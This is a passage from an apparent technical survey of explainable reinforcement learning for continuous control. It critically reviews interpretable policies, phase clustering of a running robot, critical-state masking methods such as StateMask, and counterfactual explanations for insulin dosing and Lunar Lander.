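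*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) trains a recurrent network to generate control formulas, using each formula's return as feedback. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this method produced the formula $10.03s_3+0.45s_4$ for a cart-pole task with continuous force. In the usual order of the readings, $s_3$ is the pole's angle and $s_4$ is its angular velocity. The formula pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, and pushes harder if the pole is still falling. An engineer can also see that the formula has no term for the cart's position, so nothing in it corrects the cart's drift from the middle of the track.

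A formula that uses only current readings is limited when a sensor is missing. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) adds memory variables that follow differential equations, and evolves the formulas by genetic programming. For example, if a robot measures position but not speed, a variable $m$ that drifts towards the position $x$ will lag behind when the robot moves, so $x-m$ gives a rough measure of speed. De Vries et al. report that their policies perform comparably to black-box policies, and better than formulas without memory on tasks that require it.

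**Programs.** A program can combine tests, loops and lower-level controllers. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) say the main difficulty is searching for a program, because its structure is discrete and gradient descent can't adjust it directly. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, their method requires carefully designed low-level building blocks. Such a program's readability therefore comes partly from the work of the person who designed the blocks.

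**Prototypes.** Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, build a policy from a few example states $s_i$, each paired with an action $a_i$. The mean action is

$$\mu(s)=\sum_i\frac{w_i(s)}{1+\sum_j w_j(s)}\,a_i,\qquad w_i(s)=c_i\,e^{-\tau\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2},$$

where $c_i$ is a learned weight and $\tau$ sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero, which takes over in unfamiliar states. Readers can interpret each prototype as "in a posture like this, do this", but only approximately, because two equally close prototypes with opposite torques cancel out.

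Every prototype is a state the robot visited in training, so the algorithm has to swap candidates by random search. Akrour and colleagues also tried placing prototypes by gradient descent. Gradient descent gave higher returns with the right exploration settings, but some prototypes had limbs passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate these prototypes to the robot's gait.

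**Networks with readable outputs.** *Learning a Structured Neural Network Policy for a Hopping Task* (Viereck, Kozolinsky and colleagues, 2017) keeps the network but changes its outputs. For each state, the network gives a base torque $k$, feedback gains $K$ and target joint positions $\hat x$, and the robot applies $u=k+K(x-\hat x)$. In the balancing example, an engineer could check that the gain lies between −2.2 and −0.2, the range in which deviations shrink. This is only a partial check for the real controller, because its gains change with the state. The network that computes them also remains unreadable.

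### Performance, size and physical trials

| Readable controller | Task | Size | Return compared with neural policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with constant leaves (Bastani and colleagues) | Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014, against 4,189 |
| Trees with linear leaves (Paleja and colleagues) | Six tasks, four of them driving | 300 to 600 times fewer parameters | Equal or better, by up to 33% in driving |
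| Evolved formula (*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*) | Cart-pole with continuous force | Three terms | 10,000, against 6,737 and 416 |
| Ten prototypes (Akrour and colleagues) | Ant, a simulated four-legged robot | 378 parameters, against 6,544 | Lower than both networks |

The cart-pole result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple linear rule can balance the pole and the networks' low scores mostly reflect poor training. Landajuela and colleagues provide broader evidence for formulas. Across eight benchmark tasks, their policies had a better average rank and average reward than seven deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

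The prototype results show more clearly how readability can reduce performance. Ten prototypes were enough for three simulated robots in PyBullet to walk, run or hop, but both neural baselines earned more reward on every task when the number of prototypes was small. With 40 prototypes, the ant outperformed both networks, but a two-legged walker with up to 40 learned only to keep its balance.

Readable controllers have had few physical trials. Paleja and colleagues demonstrated their trees on 14 robot cars. Viereck and colleagues transferred their network to a real one-legged hopper with two motors, whose base could move only vertically. Neither trial shows that a readable controller can run a robot with many joints outside simulation.

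### When a readable form stops being readable

People can follow a single decision through a tree of almost any size. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, but if it were balanced, each decision would take only about 13 tests. It is harder to understand how the tree produces a stride. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* criticizes VIPER because a person can always find the tests behind an action but can't work through a deep tree in their head. Long formulas have the same problem, and those with memory variables also require the reader to work out what each variable stores.

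The number of parameters is a poor guide to readability. A linear policy for the ant has 232 parameters, fewer than the policy with ten prototypes, but it multiplies each of 28 readings by a separate coefficient for each of eight motors. Few people could picture a gait from those 224 coefficients. A prototype takes 37 numbers (28 readings, eight motor commands and a weight), and a short animation can show what it does. Akrour and colleagues found that their hopper relied on only three of its ten prototypes to push off, turn the ankle and land. Training with only three from the start failed to produce hopping, so they had to remove the redundant ones by hand.

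In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people rated the team's trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. But it is easy to be more interpretable than a neural network, and these ratings don't show that people could find a fault in a tree.

Even a small tree is hard to understand if it tests raw joint velocities or pixels. For a robot with a camera, prototypes could be shown as photographs, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance may be a poor way to compare complex inputs such as images. Two photographs of the same posture can differ greatly in their pixels if the lighting changes. Some researchers narrow the problem by fitting additive models to one phase of a gait, or trees to single neurons.

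### Trees for a team of agents

Copying each agent's network into a decision tree separately can break a team's coordination. Suppose two defenders must cover two targets, and their networks divide the targets between them. If one defender's tree is too small to copy this behaviour and always sends it to the left target, the other defender's tree needs to send it to the right one, even where its own network would send it left.

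Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to teams in two ways. The simpler version, IVIPER, fits one agent's tree at a time while the other agents keep their original networks. MAVIPER runs all the trees together to collect states, then grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what each teammate's finished tree will do and drops training states where too few of the trees would match their networks. It weights each state by the gap in value between an agent's usual action and its worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions.

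The experiments used trees of up to six levels, or 64 leaves, in three simple simulated worlds with moving particles. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree and the others kept their networks, average performance stayed above 75% of the original in every task. MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was clearest when whole teams used trees. In one task, two defenders had to cover two targets, only one of which was real, against an opponent that wasn't told which. Against a range of opponents, four-level trees succeeded about 77% of the time with MAVIPER and 33% with IVIPER. In predator-prey, MAVIPER was significantly better than IVIPER in only two of the settings.

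The defenders' trees also help explain the difference. With MAVIPER, each defender's tree mostly tested that defender's position relative to a different target. With IVIPER, both trees focused on the real target, which left the other target uncovered and made it easier for the opponent to guess which target was real.

MAVIPER still needs a list of actions, both to find the worst one when computing its weights and to check whether a tree chooses the same action as its network. With continuous actions, a designer would have to decide how close two actions must be to count as a match, and the balancing example shows that no single tolerance is safe.

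In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract logical rules from single agents and teams to describe the agents without replacing their policies. Their tasks include a road intersection and a cooperative warehouse. Their measures include how closely the rules for each action match what the agent does and how far two agents' rules differ. A person must first define the terms the rules can use, so the rules can leave out anything that person didn't think to name.

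### Build it in, or explain the network afterwards?

Paleja and colleagues argue that safety-critical controllers should be readable by design, because an explanation produced afterwards may be wrong or may hold only near one state, which they consider insufficient for avoiding collisions. Akrour and colleagues argue that a simple controller may need a completely different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running. A simple controller trained to copy the complex one would only imitate running poorly, but one trained directly could learn to crawl.

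They also argue that copying errors grow with the square of the task's length, a known risk when the copy learns only from states the network visits. Bastani and colleagues prove that training on states the copy visits, weighted by Q-values, can keep the growth linear if the copy is accurate at critical moments. But the proof doesn't cover decision trees, for which VIPER is only a heuristic.

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) defend explaining trained networks directly. They argue that readable designs often sacrifice performance, scale badly to many agents and miss behaviour that emerges from the agents' interaction, and that methods such as VIPER struggle with complex models. Direct methods also work on existing networks without changing them. The paper is a proposal and does not compare the two approaches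 experimentally. They accept that saliency maps and counterfactuals can mislead, and that the field lacks reliable ways to evaluate them.

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a copied tree is meant to explain the network or replace it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. A formal check then found a starting position from which the tree could lose, a fault the original network did not have. The tree was therefore wrong as an explanation of the network, but it was useful as a replacement because the researchers could find the fault, add a node to fix it, and prove in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

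The case for replacing the network is strong when inputs have clear names and a small controller performs well, as in some driving tasks. It is much weaker for a robot that works from raw camera images, because none of the controllers above provides a readable rule over pixels. Replacement also doesn't help an investigator who needs to know why the network running during an accident acted as it did.

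## Dividing continuous behaviour into phases, skills and critical moments

A controller that runs at 50 commands a second issues 3,000 actions a minute. Someone watching a robot might ask why it leaned back before jumping, but not why it applied 0.4 newton-metres at the knee during one fiftieth of a second. Attribution multiplies the detail by assigning each input a share of each action. For a simulated runner with 17 inputs and 6 torques, that makes 102 shares per step, or 102,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. Researchers have therefore looked for larger units to explain, such as the phases of a movement, the moments that decide an outcome, or the skills that make up a task.

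### Phases in a running gait

HalfCheetah is a flat simulated robot with a front leg and a rear leg, and it earns reward by running forward. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for phases in the running of one trained HalfCheetah policy. Its 17 inputs are the height, tilt and speeds of the torso and the angles and speeds of the joints. Its 6 outputs are torques at the thighs, shins and feet. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps and analysed them as follows:

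1. They placed the 5,000 recorded states on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that puts similar states close together.
2. They grouped nearby points into $K$ clusters, for every $K$ from 2 to 20.
3. They kept the $K$ for which the current cluster best predicts the next one.
4. Within each cluster, they fitted a simple model of how the policy sets each torque.

The measure in step 3 is the transition entropy,

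$$H_c(K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(i)\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(j\mid i)\,\log p(j\mid i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of states in cluster $i$, and $p(j\mid i)$ is the share of those states that are followed by a state in cluster $j$. It is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next cluster. The lowest value came at ten clusters. The published transition counts put it at about 0.42 with natural logarithms, compared with 2.30 if the next cluster were completely random.

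The ten clusters, numbered 0 to 9, form two kinds of stride. In the shorter one, the robot is airborne with its limbs spread (0), lands on its front leg (1), pulls in its rear leg (2 and 3), leans back (4) and takes off again (5). From cluster 5, it returns directly to cluster 0 in 51% of cases. In 45%, it takes the longer stride, in which it leans further back (6), lands on its rear leg or both legs (7) and rises again (8 and 9) before returning to 0.

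For step 4, Yasui and colleagues used an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$a=b+\sum_i f_i(s_i).$$

Here $a$ is one torque, $s_i$ is one input and $b$ is a constant. The curves show which inputs matter in which phase. In the air, torso height and vertical speed strongly influence the torques. When the front leg lands, the angle of the front thigh matters more, and the policy mainly adjusts the front foot.

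The additive models reproduced between 61% and 90% of the variation in torque, depending on the phase. The fit was worst at the front-leg landing, which Yasui and colleagues attribute to sudden impact forces. They argue that an explanation needs to capture only the policy's main tendencies. That is reasonable for a description, but they don't report using the additive models to control the robot, and the balancing example showed that a close copy of a policy can still fail.

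### Whether the phases belong to the policy

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy "internally acquires" a phase structure. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they clustered the states the robot visited and never examined the activity of the network's two hidden layers. Any periodic motion passes through similar states repeatedly, so clustering those states will reveal recurring phases whatever controls the motion. For example, some mechanical walkers go down a gentle slope with no controller, and their legs still alternate between stance and swing.

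The clusters are also much shorter than what people usually call a phase. Only 244 of the 4,995 recorded transitions (about 5%) stay in the same cluster, so almost every "phase" lasts a single control step, or a twentieth of a second in the standard simulator.

The entropy measure favours this result. Suppose a stride takes exactly six steps and repeats perfectly. Six clusters of one step each have zero entropy. Two phases of three steps each describe the stride better for most purposes, but their entropy is 0.64, because a state in either phase is followed by another state in the same phase two times out of three. Counting only the transitions that leave a cluster would remove this penalty.

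The analysis of the branch at cluster 5 has a similar weakness. Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the states that led to cluster 0 and those that led to cluster 6. The torso's tilting speed contributed much more in the second group, and they infer that the policy uses it to switch between strides. But a fast-tilting body might lean too far back whatever the policy does. The contribution could also grow because tilting speed varies more in those states, even if the policy's rule is the same. Changing the tilting speed in the simulator and observing which stride follows would help separate these possibilities.

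The results are still useful as a description of how this robot runs. Nearly half of all take-offs lead to a long recovery stride, so an engineer could look there for improvements. The description covers one policy over five runs, and retraining could produce a different gait. Yasui and colleagues leave tasks without a regular rhythm to future work.

The diagram of clusters and transitions is an abstract policy graph, in which each node stands for a group of states and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, also group states to summarise a policy, and argue that methods borrowed from other areas of machine learning neglect the short-term and long-term consequences of actions. A graph makes these consequences easy to follow, but it hides the differences between states within a node. HalfCheetah's physics is deterministic, and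 a trained policy of this type normally is too, so the near-even split after cluster 5 depends on details that the clusters leave out rather than on chance.

### Ranking moments by the cost of a wrong action

Another approach is to pick out the few moments that matter most, rather than divide up a whole run. HIGHLIGHTS, introduced earlier, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes how HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of the highest-scoring states, each with the moments before and after it. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, to avoid repeating the same situation in the summary.

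*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which people watched clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. They judged the agents' relative skill better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from other summaries. However, according to the paper, such clips tend to show an agent's best performance, so they can leave out its limitations.

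With continuous actions, the importance score depends on the range of actions the designer allows. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that even in ordinary use, importance must be defined differently across environments because the available actions differ. For example, suppose that in state A the best thrust is 0 and a thrust of $a$ loses $10a^2$ of return, while in state B the best thrust is 0.9 and the loss is $4(a-0.9)^2$.

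| Allowed thrust | Best minus worst, A | Best minus worst, B | Best minus average, A | Best minus average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| −2 to 2 | 40.0 | 33.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |

State B is more critical with the narrow range but state A is more critical with the wide one, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing the best action with the average over the range, instead of with the worst action, leads to the same reversal. The critic's poor estimates for untried extreme thrusts would make the scores even less reliable.

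Another version of the score, used as a baseline in *I Don't Think So* (2021), is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. This is meaningless for continuous actions, because there is always another action almost identical to the best one, so the difference shrinks to zero. Measuring the loss from a fixed small change in thrust would avoid the problems with range limits and untried actions, and A would always score as more critical in the example. Someone would still have to decide how large a small change is at each joint.

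A large gap also doesn't identify what the agent is trying to achieve. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that states where a mistake has serious consequences are not necessarily states the agent should aim for. A robot carrying a cup past the edge of a table is at a critical moment, but its goal is to reach the shelf.

### Finding the steps that can be random

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds critical moments without using Q-values. It trains a second network, called a mask, to choose at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The mask learns to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the agent's expected return close to the original. A step's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action at that step. In Pong, for example, the agent can move randomly while the ball travels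 away from it, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

The method needs only the agent's observations and its chosen actions, so it can explain a controller whose internals are unavailable. Its ten test tasks included swinging a pendulum and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which one simulated humanoid tries to get past another. Across all ten, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

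To check the explanations, Cheng and colleagues replaced the actions in the most critical stretch of each run with random ones and measured how much the reward changed. StateMask outperformed three other methods on this test. The test favours StateMask, though, because its mask learned from randomised actions. In a more practical comparison, an attacker disrupted 10% of the steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The agent's winning rate fell by 36 percentage points when StateMask chose the steps, and by 29 when the best alternative did. In a survey of 41 people, 71% preferred StateMask's highlights of a near-optimal agent in another humanoid game. But they chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the result doesn't show that they understood the agent better.

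In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) simplified how the mask is trained. They assumed that random actions are, on average, never better than the agent's own. Under this assumption, the masked agent can't outperform the original, so the mask only needs to maximise the masked agent's return, plus a small bonus for each step it randomises. This reduced training time by about 17%, with similar accuracy. They then used the mask to improve agents by restarting training from a mix of the critical states it found and ordinary starting states. As a control, they restarted training from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited.

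| Task | Reward before | After, random states | After, mask's states | Share of gain achieved with random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |

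In the four robot tasks, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the choice of states made little difference. In driving, most of the improvement came from the choice of states. This is likely because each stride in a steady gait is much like the last, so none is decisive, whereas a car crossing traffic faces a few decisive moments. Cheng and colleagues report clearer benefits for hopping and running when the robot receives reward only after travelling some distance.

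Masks still depend on the allowed range, because they draw random actions from it. According to RICE's analysis, the mask approximates the gap between the chosen action and the average action, the measure that reversed the order of A and B above. Random torques also partly cancel over successive steps, so a long masked stretch may disturb a heavy limb less than one sustained push in the wrong direction.

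A mask can miss important moments. If a robot can recover its balance at either of two moments, the mask can randomise the robot's actions at one and leave the other alone, so only the second will look critical. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, in which a harmful step and a helpful step cancel out each other's effect on the final reward. The method also needs a simulator when random actions would be dangerous, as they would be for most robots.

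*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) applies masking to recordings instead. Its network learns to predict the return of a run from video, then finds the frames on which that prediction depends. The robot doesn't have to take random actions, but a frame can help predict success even if the robot's choice at that moment didn't matter. *MAGIC-MASK* extends StateMask to several agents, and related methods use masks to rank the agents themselves.

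### Explaining which skill comes next

Identifying critical moments helps people know when to look, but doesn't explain what the robot was doing. If a robot works in named skills, such as reaching or opening, its choice of skill could explain its behaviour. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a controller of this kind for simulated robot arms. It cuts recorded demonstrations into short segments of equal length and trains a network to represent each segment by one of 8 or 16 codes, each of which is a skill. A decision tree chooses a new skill at regular intervals, and a low-level network turns the current skill and state into motor commands.

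This gives the tree a short list of options again, even though the arm's actions are continuous. In a kitchen task, an arm had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. The state consists of 60 numbers and each action of nine. With 64 leaves, SkillTree completed an average of 2.90 of the four subtasks, compared with 3.08 for a neural controller that chooses among continuous skills. An ordinary tree trained to imitate the neural controller completed 2.11 with 987 leaves. In an office-cleaning task, SkillTree completed two subtasks and the ordinary tree completed none.

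Wen and colleagues then fitted a simpler tree to SkillTree's choices. In the kitchen task, a tree only three levels deep still completed 3.03 subtasks on average. They got the best results on most tasks by fitting the tree only to runs that had gone well, which raised the 64-leaf tree's kitchen score to 3.25. This selection makes the tree a better controller but a less reliable explanation of the original, because it leaves out the runs that went badly, which would interest an investigator most.

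The skills also start without names. To find out what each does, Wen and colleagues made the arm repeat each skill and recorded which subtasks it completed. Different skills favoured different subtasks, and the tree often chose the same skill several times in a row. A person could reasonably label such a sequence "moving the kettle." But because all segments have the same length, a skill can end halfway through a grasp.

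More importantly, the tree does not explain the low-level network, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If the arm drops the kettle, the tree shows that the agent chose a suitable skill but not why the grip failed. The humanoid controller discussed earlier has the same gap. Skill-level explanations therefore help most with mistakes in the order of a task, such as reaching for the burner too early, and least with mistakes in contact and force.

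### Forecasting what follows an action

People often want to know what a robot expects to happen next. A Q-value adds all future rewards into one number, which hides when they will arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate them again. For an outcome $o$ that the user chooses, they estimate its expected value $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

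$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\big].$$

If the outcome is an event, such as running out of fuel, the forecast for each step is the probability that the event happens at that step. If the outcome is the reward, the discounted forecasts add up to the ordinary Q-value. The method learns the expected total over one step, two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next to get the individual forecasts. It can learn from actions that the policy wouldn't take, which makes it possible to compare an action with an alternative.

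The test used a gridworld taxi that must pick up a passenger and deliver them before running out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a likely pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger after about 18 steps. Comparing the two forecasts reveals the fuel level at which the policy switches to refuelling first, which would be hard to see from the Q-values.

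The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the worst errors were much larger. For actions the policy would take, the largest error in a probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 across events. For other actions it reached 0.78, so a comparison with an alternative action could occasionally be badly wrong.

Ruggeri and colleagues leave continuous problems to future work, and their method would need changes to work for robots. The taxi forecasts cover about 30 steps, which is only 0.6 seconds for a controller running at 50 commands a second. A ten-second forecast would need 500 estimates. Changing a single command would also barely affect the forecast, just as it barely changes a Q-value. Forecasting the result of a whole skill, second by second, would avoid both problems. Someone would still have to define the events in advance, though, and the forecast would miss any event they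 hadn't listed, such as the robot knocking over a lamp.

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) modify the agent's value estimate so that it predicts each of the next $N$ rewards. This suits tasks with occasional rewards, such as delivering a passenger. It would reveal little about the HalfCheetah policy that Yasui and colleagues studied, which earned an average reward of 9.7 per step, because the forecast would be nearly flat.

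Expected values can also mislead when the outcome is a position, as the average steering angle did for the car facing an obstacle. Forecasting the probability of passing on each side avoids this problem. Where separate events are hard to define, Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting the full range of outcomes.

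## Why this action and not another: counterfactuals, reward components and causal models

People who ask why a robot did something usually have an alternative in mind, while a forecast only tells them what will probably follow the action. Suppose a lander sets its main engine to 0.63 and lands hard. An engineer might ask what different state would have led to another thrust, which thrust would have given a softer landing, or whether 0.63 served to save fuel or to keep the craft upright. Each question needs its own method, but continuous actions complicate all of them because the closest alternatives, such as a thrust of 0.630001, are too similar to 0.63 to make a useful comparison.

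### Which different state would have changed the action

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) describes 2021 work by Olson and co-authors, who looked for minimal changes to an Atari image that would alter the agent's action. When actions are discrete, such a counterfactual state lies at the boundary between one action and another. For example, if the four-command lander fires its left engine only when it tilts more than 0.1 radians, a state with a tilt of 0.1 radians shows the engineer where the action changes.

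A continuous controller often has no boundary where one action switches to another. Suppose it sets the side thrust to twice the tilt. Any change in tilt then changes the thrust, so the nearest counterfactual state is almost identical to the real one. An engineer could require the thrust to change by at least 0.1, but the tilt would then always have to change by 0.05, which only restates the factor of two. Asking about an event, such as the side thrust reversing direction, is more useful because the engineer can find the tilt at which it happens and judge whether that makes sense.

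Counterfactual states can also change too many readings to be helpful. Gajcin and colleagues used GANterfactual-RL to generate counterfactuals for the bike-sharing task, and these differed from the real state in about 69% of the 38 inputs. A tree search through the simulator reduced this to 31%, but they did not test either kind on users. In a robot, moving one joint also shifts the hand, the camera image and the contact forces, so a physically possible counterfactual will usually change many readings.

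### Which actions would have done better

For discrete actions, a 2021 method by Tsirtsis and co-authors searches for a sequence that earns more reward and differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. Counting changes is less useful when actions are continuous, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 0.5. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how far the actions move. Given a recorded trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $G(\tau)$, they look for a trajectory $\tau'$ from the same starting state that solves

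$$\min_{\tau'} D\big(\alpha(\tau),\alpha(\tau')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\tau')>G(\tau),$$

where $\alpha(\tau)$ is the sequence of actions in $\tau$. The distance adds up the relative changes:

$$D=\sum_i\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}.$$

The small positive number $\delta$ prevents division by zero. For actions with several components, vector lengths replace the absolute values.

Suppose a patient received insulin doses of 0.5 and 0.1 units, and the alternative is 0.4 and 0.15. If $\delta$ is negligible, the distance is 0.1/0.5 + 0.05/0.1 = 0.7. The second dose contributes 0.5 of this, although it changed by only half as much as the first. Raising a dose from 0.001 to 0.051, also a change of 0.05 units, would add 50 to the distance. With $\delta=0.01$ it would add about 4.5, so the choice of $\delta$, which is meant only for numerical stability, can affect which alternatives count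 as close.

Relative changes suit motors less well than they may suit insulin doses. A torque near zero often just means that a joint is at rest, but the formula gives a very large penalty for moving that joint and only a small one for changing the torque on a joint already under high torque.

As written, the problem usually has no solution. Suppose the recorded action is 0.5 and the reward is $-20(a-0.6)^2$. An action of 0.51 does better, 0.501 also does better and is closer, and so on without end. Dong and colleagues replace the strict condition with a soft penalty, which removes this problem:

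$$\max_{\tau'}\; G(\tau')-\lambda D\big(\alpha(\tau),\alpha(\tau')\big).$$

The best alternative in the example is 0.595 with $\lambda=0.1$, 0.55 with $\lambda=1$, and the recorded action itself with $\lambda=2$. The size of the suggested change therefore depends on $\lambda$, a weight the user picks.

**Training a new policy.** Dong and colleagues train one deterministic policy that generates alternatives for a whole set of recorded trajectories. They use TD3, a continuous-control algorithm that trains a policy alongside two critics and relies on the lower of their two estimates, to avoid overestimating. Training repeats these steps:

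1. Pick a recorded trajectory and start the simulator from its first state.
2. Run the new policy for the same number of steps, adding random noise to its actions so that it explores.
3. Subtract $\lambda D$ from the reward at the last step.
4. Store the results, and use batches of stored steps to update the critics and, less often, the policy.

The penalty in step 3 depends on every action in both sequences, but the critics receive only the current state and action, so they can learn only an average penalty. The policy also receives only the state, so it can't stay close to two recordings that have different actions in the same state. Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that this sparse feedback may limit training on long or finely controlled tasks. Since the distance is a sum over steps, one could apply the penalty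 at each step, provided the policy also received the recorded action as an input.

Some actions may have to stay fixed. For example, a doctor might prescribe 0.03 units of insulin at each step whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues remove such states from the learning problem. When the patient enters one, the doctor's rule sets the dose until glucose leaves that range, and then the new policy chooses doses again.

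When the environment is random, the same policy can produce many trajectories. The original problem is to find the single best one, but Dong and colleagues maximise the average outcome instead, arguing that outcomes are rarely far from it. The best outcome can't be worse than the average, so a high average guarantees a good best case, but not the highest possible one. Suppose one policy always earns 10, and another earns 50 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Maximising the average selects the first, even though the second can reach 50. The average is arguably the better target for an explanation, because an alternative that works only with luck is little guide to what the agent should have done.

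### Results on insulin dosing and Lunar Lander

The insulin experiments used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each trajectory covered one hour in 20 steps, the same number of steps as in the Lunar Lander experiments. In the paper's introductory example, an hour of treatment earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7.

Dong and colleagues counted a success if at least one of a fixed number of generated alternatives earned more reward than the recording. In the insulin task, they generated ten alternatives per recording. This measure is generous, because ten independent attempts with a 15% chance of success each would give a success rate of about 80%. As a baseline, they ran the original agent again from the same starting state.

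| Task | Any action can change | Original policy in constrained states | Fixed action in constrained states | Original agent run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, one patient | 53% | 47% | 53% | 44% |
| Insulin, several patients | 44% | 40% | 48% | 39% |
| Lander, one gravity setting | 81% | 65% | 31% | 61% |
| Lander, three gravity settings | 82% | 54% | 42% | 50% |

As the last column shows, running the original agent again, with no attempt to improve it, produced a better trajectory in 39% to 61% of cases. Much of the success therefore required no new policy. The test sets were also small, with 18 recordings for insulin and 12 for the lander. The unconstrained method's advantage amounts to one or two recordings for insulin and two to four for the lander. The success rate of "over 50–80%" in AIhub's summary is too high for the insulin task with several patients, where no version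 reached 50%.

The constraint required the lander to keep both throttles at zero whenever it was drifting sideways slowly. With one gravity setting, this halved the success rate relative to the baseline, though the paper describes the result as slightly below the baseline. The baseline had an advantage because it didn't have to obey the constraint.

A second measure compares the reward gained with the distance moved. By this measure, the unconstrained method beat the baseline in 94% of the relevant cases with three gravity settings, but in only 38% with one. With one setting, running the agent again was therefore usually at least as efficient at finding a better trajectory.

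The trajectories may also be too short to show an alternative's later effects. An insulin dose can keep acting after the hour ends, so a sequence that looks better within the hour might cause dangerously low glucose later. For a lander with 50 control steps a second, 20 steps last only 0.4 seconds.

### What a better trajectory explains

Even a clearly better trajectory does not show why the original agent acted as it did. The method needs recorded trajectories and a simulator, but it does not examine the agent's network, so two agents that produced the same recording for different reasons would get the same explanation. The explanation still helps an engineer improve the agent by showing where it could have performed better. To learn more about the agent, the engineer could use its critic to rate the better actions. Low ratings would suggest that the agent had learned the wrong values, while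 high ratings would suggest that the policy was not choosing the actions its critic preferred.

Running the simulator again also mixes the effect of the new actions with luck. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, hold the luck fixed. They describe each step as

$$s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t,u_t),$$

where $u_t$ stands for the random influences on that step. They assume that each recorded step determines $u_t$ uniquely, so they can recover it and replay the episode with different actions. Suppose $g$ simply adds its three inputs, and a robot at position 0 takes action 1 and ends up at 1.3. Then $u_t$ must have been 0.3, so an action of 0.5 would have taken the robot to 0.8. A fresh simulation would draw a new $u_t$ and might end at 0.2 or 0.9.

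What would have happened if the agent had acted differently is closer to what an accident investigator wants to know, but answering that requires a model of how chance affects the outcome. Two models can fit the same recordings perfectly and still give different answers. In their experiments, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a single random influence acts on each reading. This assumption may not hold for a robot, since friction and an uneven floor can both affect the speed of the same foot.

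Their method allows continuous states but only discrete actions. They prove that finding the best sequence with at most $k$ changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their search still guarantees the best answer if similar states evolve similarly. That assumption is reasonable for the critical-care patients they studied, but it fails when there is physical contact. If one foot strikes the floor during a control step and another foot, slightly higher, just misses it, their speeds afterwards can differ greatly, however small the difference in height.

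### Which goal the action served

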